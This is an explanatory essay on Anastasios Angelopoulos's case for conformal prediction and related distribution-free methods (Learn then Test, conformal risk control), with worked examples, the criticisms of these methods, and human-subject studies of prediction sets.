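# Anastasios Angelopoulos's case for distribution-free guarantees as a basis for trustworthy AI

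## Angelopoulos's argument and the method behind it

Anastasios Angelopoulos is a statistician and machine-learning researcher who works on conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching a margin of error to the output of any predictive model. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Michael I. Jordan and Jitendra Malik, and wrote a tutorial with Stephen Bates, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2022). He now runs Arena, which grew out of a student project at Berkeley. Arena ranks AI models using more than 82 million votes by their users, according to Endeavor's *Anastasios Angelopoulos* (2026). In October 2026, Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026) put the company's value at $3.1 billion.

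In the abstract of his January 2025 Stanford talk, *Statistical foundations of trustworthy AI engineering*, Angelopoulos wrote that almost all of his research had focused on one question: "How can we build trustworthy systems from untrustworthy AI algorithms?"

### The argument

Angelopoulos starts from the premise that AI models are unreliable. They pick up biases and spurious associations from their data, and engineers cannot easily debug them because they are statistical objects. As a result, he said, they are "wrong in unpredictable ways", which he considered unacceptable in hospitals, power plants and financial institutions.

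Most classifiers report a probability for each possible answer, but those probabilities come out of the same training as the answers and can be just as far off, so they can't be relied on to flag doubtful answers. Angelopoulos made this point in August 2021, in the comments under a blog post by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* (2021). He wrote that a model's built-in notion of uncertainty can be "terribly wrong, all the time, and we would never know ...".

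Someone with labelled examples that the model has never seen can run the model on them and record how often and how badly it errs, without any theory of how it works internally. Angelopoulos concludes that a wrapper built from those records can have a guarantee that the model itself cannot. The combined system becomes trustworthy in one respect that its builders have stated in advance, even though the model remains untrustworthy.

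Guaranteeing a limit on future errors is harder than recording past ones. A record of past errors supports such a guarantee only if future cases resemble past ones, and even then a small sample can mislead. Conformal prediction makes the step from record to guarantee exact. Angelopoulos has kept the underlying diagnosis since moving into business. In a 2026 interview at Stanford, Frontier Systems' *Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena*, he said that nobody yet knows how to deploy AI reliably and that a lack of measurement is part of the problem. Arena's rankings are a different kind of measurement, based on users' preferences, and do not come with the guarantee that conformal prediction gives.

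### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The version that Angelopoulos mostly teaches is split conformal prediction, so called because it keeps the data for training the model apart from the data for checking it. The user treats the model as a black box, which means using only its inputs and outputs and assuming nothing about how it works inside. In place of a single answer the procedure returns a prediction set, the set of answers that it does not rule out for a given input. The user picks an error level α, such as 0.1, and wants the set to contain the true answer with probability at least 1−α. Angelopoulos and Bates give the recipe in four steps:

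1. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer y fits the model's output for the input x. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model assigns to y will do.
2. Gather a calibration set of n labelled examples, unseen in training, and compute the score of the true answer for each.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
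4. For a new input, score every possible answer and keep those whose score is at most q.

Suppose the model names the animal in a photograph, the calibration set has 19 photographs, and α is 0.1. Then (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If the two largest scores are 0.74 and 0.93, the threshold is 0.74, and the prediction set for a new photograph includes every animal to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.74 = 0.26.

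For a blurred photograph, the model gives 0.48 to fox squirrel, 0.31 to grey fox and 0.12 to marmot. The scores are 0.52, 0.69 and 0.88, so the set includes fox squirrel and grey fox but not marmot. For a sharp photograph with 0.97 on fox squirrel, the set contains only fox squirrel. If the user repeats the procedure many times, each time with new calibration photographs and a new photograph to classify, the set will contain the right animal in at least 18 out of 20 cases on average.

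Nineteen examples keep the arithmetic simple, but Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 500, for which the threshold at α = 0.1 is the 451st smallest score. The method also works when the model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, instead of choosing from a list of classes. The score can then be the distance between the prediction and the truth, and the prediction set becomes an interval from q below the prediction to q above it.

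### Why the guarantee holds

The proof depends on exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable when their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, although they are not independent, since drawing an ace first makes a second ace less likely.

Someone who knew which animal was in the new photograph could compute its score too, giving 20 scores when combined with the 19 from the calibration photographs. The user chose the model and the score before looking at any of these 20 photographs, so one fixed rule turns each photograph into its score. If the photographs are exchangeable, the scores are too. Assuming for now that no two scores are equal, the new score has a 1/20 probability of holding each of the 20 ranks, from smallest to largest.

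The prediction set includes the true animal when its score does not exceed the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most 17 calibration scores are below the true animal's score, so that it ranks 18th or lower among all 20 scores, counting from the smallest. All 20 ranks are equally likely, so the probability that the set includes the true animal is 18/20, or 0.9.

Nothing in this depends on the number 19. Write k for ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The true answer is in the set with probability k/(n+1), and because rounding up adds less than one to (n+1)(1−α), that probability lies in a narrow band:

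1−α ≤ k/(n+1) ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1)

For 19 examples the upper end of the band is 0.95, and for 500 it is about 0.902. The lower bound holds even if some scores are equal, but the upper bound holds only if there are no ties. In the extreme case where every answer gets the same score, every answer sits exactly at the threshold, so the set contains all of them and coverage is 100 per cent whatever α the user chose. In their textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2026), Angelopoulos, Rina Foygel Barber and Bates deal with this by adding to the upper bound the probability that the new score ties with another. A user can also break ties with a tiny amount of random noise.

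In the proof, the new score is ranked along with the n calibration scores, which is why the recipe uses n+1. With 20 calibration examples, the new score has 21 possible ranks. For 90 per cent coverage, the recipe uses the 19th smallest calibration score, which gives 19/21, or about 0.905. The 18th smallest would give only 18/21, or about 0.857, even though 18 is 90 per cent of 20. This correction makes the result a finite-sample guarantee, which holds exactly at the user's sample size and not only in the limit of infinite data.

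With a very small calibration set, that exact guarantee still holds but can be worthless. With eight examples and α = 0.1, the method needs the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so it sets the threshold to infinity and returns every possible answer. To rule anything out, the method needs at least 9 calibration examples for an error level of 10 per cent, 99 for 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent, so applications where errors must be very rare need much larger calibration sets.

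The probability here is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, and it is a weaker guarantee than 90 per cent confidence about a particular photograph.

### What the method assumes, and what a bad model costs

The guarantee is called distribution-free because it is valid whatever probability distribution the data come from. When the statistician R. A. Fisher gave a formula for a 95 per cent prediction interval in 1935, he assumed that the observations came from a normal distribution, the bell curve, as Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk recount in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (2008). Later nonparametric methods dropped that assumption but usually kept some condition on the smoothness of the distribution. The rank argument uses neither assumption, and it does not require the model to be accurate or to improve with more data.

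The guarantee does not hold when the data distribution changes between calibration and use, because the new case is then no longer exchangeable with the old ones. A commenter named Keith raised this objection under Hullman's post. He wrote that the claim does not apply if a new case does not look like a sample from the held-out data, and that there are no "assumption free inferences". Angelopoulos agreed about exchangeability and answered that "it's hard to do any statistics at all without a statistical assumption". Both are right, but the remaining assumption concerns how cases reach the system, so improving the model cannot make it true. A user can help satisfy it by picking the calibration examples at random from the stream of cases that the system will serve, as long as that stream stays the same.

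The calibration examples must also not be in the model's training data. A model tends to fit its training data too well, so the scores on those data are too low, and a threshold based on them would exclude too many answers.

It is harder to accept that the guarantee sets no conditions on the model. Hullman compared the idea to the miller's daughter in *Rumpelstiltskin*, who had to spin straw into gold, and found it strange that such strong claims were made for a technique whose usefulness "still depends heavily on certain choices". Angelopoulos and Bates had already attributed the same doubt to a sceptical reader and answered it with a deliberately useless model. If the model's scores are random noise, the true answer's score is noise like all the others, so the ranks are still equally likely and the proof still holds. But every wrong answer has the same chance of entering the set as the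 right one. With 1,000 possible classes and 90 per cent coverage, the set would hold about 900 of them.

So a poor model keeps its guarantee but produces larger sets. Shafer and Vovk had already distinguished these two properties, calling them validity and efficiency. A method is valid if its sets contain the truth as often as promised, and efficient if they are usually small enough to be informative. Exchangeability is enough for validity, but efficiency depends on the data and the score, and so, in most applications, on the model.

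Angelopoulos acknowledges that validity is worth little by itself. When Keith objected that coverage is a very weak property, Angelopoulos offered a better example than Keith's own: a procedure that ignores the input and returns the full list of possible answers with probability 1−α and an empty set with probability α. It has exactly the promised coverage but gives the user no information. Conformal prediction, in his account, also uses whatever the model has learned. Deep networks often perform well although nobody can prove anything about them, and their probabilities, even when unreliable, often separate easy cases from hard ones. A threshold on those probabilities keeps that separation and corrects the error rate. If the probabilities contain no information, the sets are uninformative, but Angelopoulos replies that in such a case "you never had any hope of success".

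That is a fair defence, and it means that the method's practical usefulness depends largely on the choice of score. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the most important decision in applying the method. Their simplest example is the distance between prediction and truth. It gives every case an interval of the same width, which is wider than necessary where the data have little noise and doesn't show where they have more. Dividing that distance by an estimate of the local noise makes the intervals wider for harder cases and narrower for easier ones. Another score starts with the model's estimates of a lower and an upper limit and moves both outwards or inwards by the same amount until the coverage is right. All three scores have the same guarantee, so a user can't choose between them on that basis alone.

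### Where the method came from

Angelopoulos did not invent conformal prediction, and his tutorial with Bates devotes several pages to its history. Vovk, a former student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, developed the framework with Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999. It grew out of Kolmogorov's work on what makes a finite sequence random. The idea of an answer with a high score developed from that of an observation that stands out from its sequence. Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing a book on the subject.

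The original form, now called full conformal prediction, uses all the data for training and has no separate calibration set. For each possible answer, the user adds the new case to the data with that answer attached, retrains the model, and checks whether the new case looks out of place. Retraining for every candidate answer is infeasible for a large neural network and impossible for someone who can only query another company's model. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split form, which trains the model once, or not at all if it already exists. Angelopoulos's argument about black-box models depends on the split form, because it requires a method that can be added to an existing model without retraining it.

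Shafer and Vovk designed the method for predictions made one after another, with each true answer revealed before the next prediction. In that setting the errors are independent, so a 95 per cent method is right about 95 per cent of the time over a long run. Users of split conformal classifiers, however, usually calibrate once and then predict for a long time without learning the true answers.

The statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman and their colleagues made the method popular in the United States, and Angelopoulos and Bates say they learned of it through that work. Angelopoulos has extended the method, taught it and argued for it. His extensions include versions that limit kinds of loss other than a missed answer, and by February 2026 this work included *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026). His teaching is unusually practical for this area of statistics. The tutorial,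 which also appeared in a journal as *Conformal Prediction: A Gentle Introduction* (2023), gives a few lines of Python for most of its methods and links to notebooks that run them on real data. The textbook with Barber and Bates collects the proofs.

### How Angelopoulos presented it

The pitch for these methods has varied. In the abstract of his July 2022 talk *Beyond Conformal Prediction*, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Angelopoulos offered rigorous intervals for any prediction task, model and dataset "for free". The abstract of a March 2023 talk, *Tutorial on Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, names no presenter but repeats most of his text word for word. Its main subject is conformal prediction instead of a related method called Learn then Test, and it offers the intervals "for little computational cost".

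The later wording is more accurate. The computation is trivial, since it amounts to sorting a list of scores. But someone has to label the calibration examples, and in medicine, the application Angelopoulos mentions most, this may require a specialist's time. "Any dataset" also needs a qualification, because the data must be exchangeable with future cases.

The earliest of his three descriptions, in August 2021 comments on Hullman's post, is also the most careful. He suggested treating distribution-free methods more as an "insurance policy" on top of a model that already estimates its own uncertainty well than as a solution for every purpose. If the model does not, he wrote, the average guarantee is "essentially all you can hope for", and it "doesn't solve everything". In the form described so far, the guarantee limits only how often the set omits the true answer, so missing a cancer counts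 the same as missing a harmless rash.

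## From prediction sets to limits on the harm of a decision

A doctor who receives the set "eczema or melanoma" still has to decide whether to order a biopsy, and the guarantee covers only the set. Critics of conformal prediction have made this point, and Angelopoulos largely accepts it.

### Recht's objection

In early 2024 the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht questioned the value of these guarantees in a series of blog posts. Jessica Hullman (2024) summarised and answered the posts in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* Recht complained that researchers in the field value guarantees more than useful sets. Their theorems concern coverage, not the width of the intervals, and can guarantee 95 per cent coverage from only two data points.

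Recht also argued that the guarantee hardly matters where people can correct a wrong action. For example, a doctor who prescribes the wrong cream can see the patient again and change the prescription. "What matters is whether you can do something when your predictions are wrong," he wrote. If you can, he thought, a single best guess followed by corrections is enough for nearly optimal decisions.

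Hullman accepted the limitations but not that conclusion. A hurried doctor who sees several candidate diagnoses may consider one they would not have thought of. A conformal set also usually grows with the model's uncertainty, whereas the obvious alternative, a fixed number of the model's top answers, is equally long for easy and hard cases. She conceded that extra candidates could also distract the doctor. She thought nobody could judge the method without knowing the decision and what the person would see instead.

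In a comment under her post, the statistician Andrew Gelman distinguished a stream of small decisions, where a user can keep adapting, from one big decision with little room to adapt. He doubted that point predictions could be nearly optimal for the big decision. He gave the example of a forecast that a candidate will get 49 per cent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The point prediction is a loss, but if the forecast follows a bell curve, the candidate has about a 37 per cent chance of winning. In the lecture note *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Osvaldo Simeone (2026) likewise holds that how a system represents uncertainty determines how well it acts.

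Recht's argument is strong where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. In much of medicine, mistakes are harmful and irreversible, because the options left after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than the original ones. But the argument still shows that a user needs to know how much harm a mistake would do, which coverage doesn't measure.

In a May 2023 comment under Hullman's *using predictions from arbitrary models to get tighter confidence intervals* (2023), Angelopoulos conceded that usually nobody cares about prediction sets; "we care about some downstream decision". He was explaining why he had turned to prediction-powered inference, which combines a few labelled examples with many model predictions to estimate a scientific quantity, where the confidence interval itself is the goal. For other decisions, he had been working since 2021 on a different approach, in which the user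 defines how bad each outcome is and the guarantee limits that harm directly.

### Learn then Test

A model might estimate, for each pixel in an image of the gut, the probability that it belongs to a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the system marks the pixels whose probability is above it. The loss measures how bad the result is in one case, for example by the share of the polyp that the system fails to mark. The risk is the average loss over new cases.

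Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests. For a loss between 0 and 1, the procedure has four steps:

1. List N candidate thresholds and choose a tolerated risk α and a failure probability δ.
2. For each threshold, take as the hypothesis to disprove that its risk is above α.
3. Compute the average loss R̂ of each threshold on the calibration set and convert it into a p-value. If the threshold really is unsafe, its p-value will be at or below any level u with probability at most u.
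4. Correct for the number of tests, and certify the thresholds whose p-values are small enough.

The simplest p-value comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. When R̂ is below α, it is

p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²)

The fourth step is necessary because someone who tests a hundred unsafe thresholds will probably find one that looks safe by luck. The Bonferroni correction certifies only thresholds with p ≤ δ/N, which becomes very strict when N is large. Fixed sequence testing is often better. The user orders the thresholds in advance, starting with the one most likely to be safe, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

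With probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets, every certified threshold has a risk of at most α. The user can therefore choose the certified threshold that does best on some other measure, even using the same data. The loss can have any shape, and the method can limit several losses at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this by giving an object detector three simultaneous guarantees. If no threshold passes, the method certifies nothing, which is the right outcome when the model is too poor to meet the user's limit. The proof assumes independent draws, a somewhat stronger condition than exchangeability.

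### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the expected loss without any tests. They describe the system by a setting λ, where a larger λ means more caution; in the polyp example, the system marks every pixel with a probability of at least 1−λ. If no loss can exceed B, the method uses the smallest λ for which

(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

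The left side is the average loss over n+1 cases if the new case turns out as badly as possible. The guarantee is that the expected loss on a new case is at most α, averaged over calibration sets as well as new cases. If the loss is 1 when a prediction set omits the true answer and 0 otherwise, the formula gives exactly the threshold of split conformal prediction.

The proof compares the user's λ with the λ chosen by someone who already knows the new case's loss. That person would choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss over all n+1 cases at or below α. Since the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at that λ is at most α. The user doesn't know the new loss and assumes the worst, so the user's λ is at least as large. If a larger λ never increases the loss, the user's expected loss is also at most α.

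That last step needs a monotone loss, one that never rises as λ grows. Without this condition the guarantee can fail completely. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever α the user chose. One repair replaces the loss at each λ with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but makes the system far too cautious unless the loss was already nearly monotone.

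They tested the method on polyp images with 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits, the system missed 9.87 per cent of the polyp on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The average is just under the 10 per cent limit, as the theory predicts, but with that spread many individual splits exceeded it.

The main practical difference from Learn then Test is that conformal risk control accepts a higher observed loss. Suppose n = 1,000, α = δ = 0.1, the loss is between 0 and 1, and one threshold is fixed in advance. In Learn then Test, the Hoeffding test certifies that threshold only if the observed loss is at most about 0.066. A sharper p-value that the Learn then Test paper recommends raises this limit to about 0.08. A Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds lowers the Hoeffding limit to about 0.041. Conformal risk control accepts an observed loss of up to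 about 0.099.

The stricter test gives a stronger guarantee. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the system for years may draw an unlucky calibration set, leaving its risk above 0.1 the whole time. Learn then Test limits the probability of this to 10 per cent. Conformal risk control sets no such limit because it controls only the average risk, so one hospital's high risk can be offset by another's low risk.

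### Losses that can rise with caution

Monotone losses leave out part of what matters in most decisions. A system can always miss less of a polyp by marking more of the image, and a limit on missed tissue doesn't limit how much healthy tissue it marks. A loss that measures the healthy share of the marked area may rise or fall as the threshold changes, so it need not be monotone.

Abstention has the same difficulty. Suppose a classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold θ, and the user wants at most a share α of its answers to be wrong. This means keeping the expected loss at or below α, where the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and α for an abstention. Raising θ turns some wrong answers into abstentions, which lowers the loss, but it also turns some right answers into abstentions, which raises it.

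In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, which he wrote alone in February 2026, Angelopoulos replaces monotonicity with stability. A rule for choosing θ is stable if leaving one case out of the data barely changes the losses that result. Let D be the n calibration cases together with the new case, and D₋ᵢ the same data without case i. Let A be the user's rule, and A* a reference rule that sees all n+1 cases and is needed only for the proof. Writing ℓ(Zᵢ; θ) for the loss on case i at setting θ, A is β-stable with respect to A* if

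E[ (1/(n+1)) Σᵢ ℓ(Zᵢ; A(D₋ᵢ)) ] ≤ E[ (1/(n+1)) Σᵢ ℓ(Zᵢ; A*(D)) ] + β

The left side measures the loss on each case in turn, using a rule fitted without that case. The reference rule on the right is fitted to all the cases. The number β limits the extra loss from leaving out the case being evaluated.

By Theorem 1, the user's rule has an expected loss of at most α on a new case if the data are exchangeable, the rules ignore the order of the data, and the reference rule has an expected loss of at most α−β on that case. By exchangeability, every term on the left has the same expected value, which is the expected loss of the user's rule on a new case after calibration on n others. Every term on the right likewise has an expected value equal to the expected loss of the reference rule, which is at most α−β, and adding β gives α. Angelopoulos shows that β is zero for monotone losses, so the earlier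 guarantee is a special case.

β is difficult to find. For general losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos proves a bound assuming independent data, a grid of settings, and a fully cautious setting with no loss. The excess over α shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,000 cases and 101 settings, it can still reach about 0.075, which would take up three quarters of a risk limit of 0.1.

In his experiments he therefore estimates β with the bootstrap. He draws many artificial datasets from the calibration set with replacement, leaves out each case in turn, and averages the change in loss. The user then subtracts the estimate from α before calibrating.

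On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, he used 1,000 cases to calibrate a classifier that could abstain, with a target of 90 per cent accuracy on the cases it answered. The estimated β was 0.006, and the correction raised accuracy from just under 90 per cent to just over. Learn then Test was much more conservative, and its results varied more between resamplings. In a polyp test with 500 calibration cases, the loss was the share of the marked area that was not polyp. Here β was about 0.00007, and the correction made almost no difference.

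These results are good, but the ImageNet figure shows that the correction is sometimes necessary, and nobody has proved that the bootstrap estimate of β is large enough. Angelopoulos says that its validity in this setting "is not trivial" and leaves a proof to future work. The theorem holds exactly for a true bound on β, but with an estimate the guarantee is a well-supported approximation. Extending the method to general losses has therefore lost some of the rigour that distinguished conformal prediction from other ways of expressing uncertainty. Learn then Test keeps a finite-sample guarantee for the same losses, but it abstains more often or marks fewer pixels.

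### What happens when people use the sets

A guarantee on a system's output does not determine what a person will do with that output. Two large experiments published in 2024 tested how people use ordinary prediction sets. Both used RAPS, a version of conformal prediction that Angelopoulos and colleagues designed to keep sets small.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. People identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, picked the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw a conformal set. The experimenters calibrated both kinds of list to the same coverage and told participants that coverage, but showed no probabilities or ranking.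 The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in units of their standard deviation.

| Task | Possible answers | Average size of conformal set | Accuracy gain over top three (d) | Accuracy gain over no help (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 0.5 (p = 0.01) | 0.8 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 0.4 (p = 0.02) | 1.0 |
| Names | 20 | 1.82 | 0.7 (p = 0.0008) | 1.0 |

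Conformal sets improved accuracy in all three tasks. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1 per cent with conformal sets and 55.4 per cent with the model's top three answers. The sets had no consistent effect on speed. Most of the benefit came from cases where the set held a single answer. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less well-tuned procedure and larger sets, accuracy fell to 56.9 per cent. They can't say how much of the gain came from the sets being shorter and how much from the information that their varying length gave people.

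The researchers departed from their preregistered plan by replacing a Twitter dataset that turned out to contain many non-English sentences and by using a simpler statistical test. Neither change looks serious. On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with its help. For emotions, its top answer was right 67.2 per cent of the time. For some kinds of object that the model recognised badly, its prediction sets also made people less accurate than they were without help.

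The study from Hullman's group found less benefit. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Participants had either no help, the model's top answer or top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set with 95 per cent coverage. On normal images, people with conformal sets were less accurate than people with the top answer or the top ten. On images the researchers had degraded with heavy blur, snow or frost, conformal sets gave a small advantage.

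Set size probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. In Hullman's *conformal prediction and people* (2024), the sets averaged about 11 labels for easy normal images, 30 for hard normal images and 61 for hard degraded images, compared with fewer than three in the other trial. The comparison lists also differed, and showing the model's probabilities already gives people some information about its uncertainty. On the degraded images used in the test, the conformal sets contained the right label 95 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the top ten, so their advantage there may simply reflect better coverage.

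The person's freedom to choose also matters. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Straitouri and Rodriguez compared people who had to choose from the prediction set with people who could choose any of 16 labels. The results suggest that the restriction makes decisions more accurate when the model is well calibrated. But people restricted to the set cannot overrule the system, which is hard to accept when a doctor has information that the model lacks.

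The two 2024 experiments tested members of the public and counted every mistake equally when scoring accuracy. Neither used a system calibrated with Learn then Test or conformal risk control, so neither tests Angelopoulos's own answer to the objection. Later work has not settled whether ordinary sets help people make decisions. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (March 2025), Hullman, Wu and colleagues still called the sets' value for human decisions "elusive", because it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to what decision makers want and how they choose.

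## What an average guarantee says about a single case

A doctor who reads a prediction set wants to know how likely it is to contain the right diagnosis for the patient in the room. Split conformal prediction guarantees something else: the probability that a set contains the right answer for a patient drawn at random. Write C(X) for the prediction set at an input X, and Y for the true answer. Then

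marginal coverage means P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−α

conditional coverage means P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1−α for every input x

With marginal coverage, a high success rate on some inputs can make up for a low one on others. Conditional coverage doesn't allow this, but conformal prediction doesn't guarantee conditional coverage.

### Where the errors fall

Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the difference with two groups, one with 90 per cent of the population and the other with 10 per cent. If the prediction sets always contain the true answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, marginal coverage is still exactly 90 per cent, which satisfies a 90 per cent guarantee.

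*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, and the predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients overall. They could still be wrong for everyone under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. That may be acceptable to a hospital planning its budget, because its errors average out over all its patients, but accurate predictions for other patients don't help a 20-year-old whose own prediction is wrong.

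Coverage can also vary with the size of the set, and users read a small set as a sign of confidence. Suppose a classifier returns a single answer for 60 per cent of inputs, and those answers are correct 85 per cent of the time. For the other 40 per cent it returns larger sets, which contain the correct answer 97.5 per cent of the time. Average coverage is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.975 = 0.9, which meets a 90 per cent guarantee, but the single answers are wrong six times as often as the larger sets.

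A commenter under Hullman's 2024 post on the usefulness of prediction sets warned that people will assume the answer in a single-answer set is right at least 90 per cent of the time, and that this can be badly wrong. Hullman accepted the risk and suggested that a system might withhold very small sets. That would lose some of the benefit of prediction sets, since people in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues gained most from sets with a single answer.

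### The procedure and the prediction in hand

Recht objects that average guarantees confuse the probability that the algorithm is correct with the probability that the prediction is correct. Hullman compared this to a familiar complaint about confidence intervals, whose guarantee also applies to the method and not the particular interval. She thought conformal sets might mislead people more, because each set is about a specific case, while the guarantee may not depend on anything specific to that case.

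Angelopoulos had said much the same in August 2021, in the comments under Hullman's earlier post. He wrote that the guarantee is "!!!ON AVERAGE!!!" and that perhaps the "surgeon general's warning should be bigger". He explained that the method may do very poorly on some kinds of input and cover others too often, and may make all its errors on one class. He called progress towards conditional guarantees a main focus of the field.

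So he and Recht agree on what the theorem guarantees but differ on how much the guarantee is worth. For Angelopoulos, that depends on further checks. In their tutorial, he and Bates call adaptivity, meaning small sets for easy inputs and large ones for hard inputs, "non-negotiable" in practice, but say the coverage guarantee does not imply it. They recommend measuring coverage separately for each group of people and for each range of set sizes, then looking at the lowest figure. In the examples above, the lowest figures would be 0 and 85 per cent, so either check would reveal a problem that the 90 per cent average hides.

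Some people who apply conformal prediction in medicine have missed the warning. Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* lists four misreadings, one of which is that the method measures the uncertainty about an individual. She cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that starts from the idea that each patient is unique and recommends conformal prediction for its "personalized measures of uncertainty". The prediction set does depend on the patient's data, but the probability attached to it is an average across patients.

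It is also a misreading to think that the score makes the method robust to distribution shift, or that such robustness is possible without further assumptions. A sceptic might wrongly dismiss all conformal methods because the simplest one has only marginal coverage, but others have guarantees for particular groups or classes.

A reader asked Hullman whether it is fair to say that the model cannot classify a patient at the chosen error level if the set contains two diagnoses. She agreed, as long as nobody takes this to mean that the probability of either diagnosis for that patient is known.

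### Why no method can promise more for every input

Conditional coverage would answer Recht's objection, but no informative method can guarantee it for every distribution, because a distribution can behave differently at one input without the data showing it. Vovk proved this in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014.

Suppose the input includes a continuous measurement, such as a blood value recorded so finely that no two patients share it, and one patient has the value x. Suppose also that a second world is identical except that every patient within a tiny distance of x has some extreme outcome y. If that distance is small enough, a sample of any given size will almost certainly include none of these patients. The data then look the same in both worlds, so the method produces practically the same set at x.

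Conditional coverage in the second world requires that set to contain y with probability at least 1−α. Since y could have been any number, the set must contain each number with at least that probability, so its expected length is infinite. If the answer is one of 1,000 classes, then by the same argument the set must hold at least 900 of them on average when α = 0.1, which is no better than a model whose scores are random noise.

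Collecting more data does not help, because the tiny region can always be made smaller. Assuming smoothness does help, since it implies that patients with nearly equal inputs have similar outcomes. Coverage can then approach 1−α at each input as the sample grows, but the guarantee is no longer distribution-free or exact at a finite sample size. The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur, such as a patient's sex, because the data contain many examples of each value.

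Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, with coverage of at least 1−α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to get it is to demand marginal coverage of 1−αδ, which is 99.5 per cent when α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If more than 10 per cent of the sets were wrong in a group containing 5 per cent of patients, those errors alone would exceed the 0.5 per cent of all cases that this target allows.

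They proved that when inputs are continuous, no method with this guarantee can have substantially shorter intervals on average. If prediction errors follow the same bell curve for every patient, an interval with 99.5 per cent coverage is about 1.7 times as wide as one with 90 per cent. The smallest usable calibration set also grows from 9 examples to 199.

A guarantee for every group requires such wide intervals because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of naming, such as dissimilar patients who happen to have received wrong sets. Patients are more likely to care about results for people who resemble them. Barber and colleagues therefore also studied guarantees for a limited collection of groups, and showed that the intervals stay informative only if the collection is not too rich.

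### The average over calibration sets

Marginal coverage is also an average over calibration sets, so the true coverage rate of a system calibrated once may be above or below 90 per cent. Vovk worked out how that rate varies. For independent data without tied scores, it follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

coverage ~ Beta(n+1−l, l), where l is (n+1)α rounded down

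With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution and is typically between 0.88 and 0.92. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore consider about 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes. With the 19 animal photographs in the earlier example, the distribution is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is still 0.9, but coverage has about an 8 per cent chance of being below 0.8.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this matters in medicine, where labelled data are scarce. The usual guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and a clinic that calibrates only once can't rely on that average. Users may still think that a small calibration set is good enough, because the guarantee holds for any sample size.

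They tested this on a model that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types. With 10 calibration images and a target of 90 per cent, 19 per cent of calibrations gave coverage below 85 per cent. The Beta formula predicts 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. With 200 images, no calibration gave coverage below 85 per cent, and the formula predicts that fewer than 2 per cent would.

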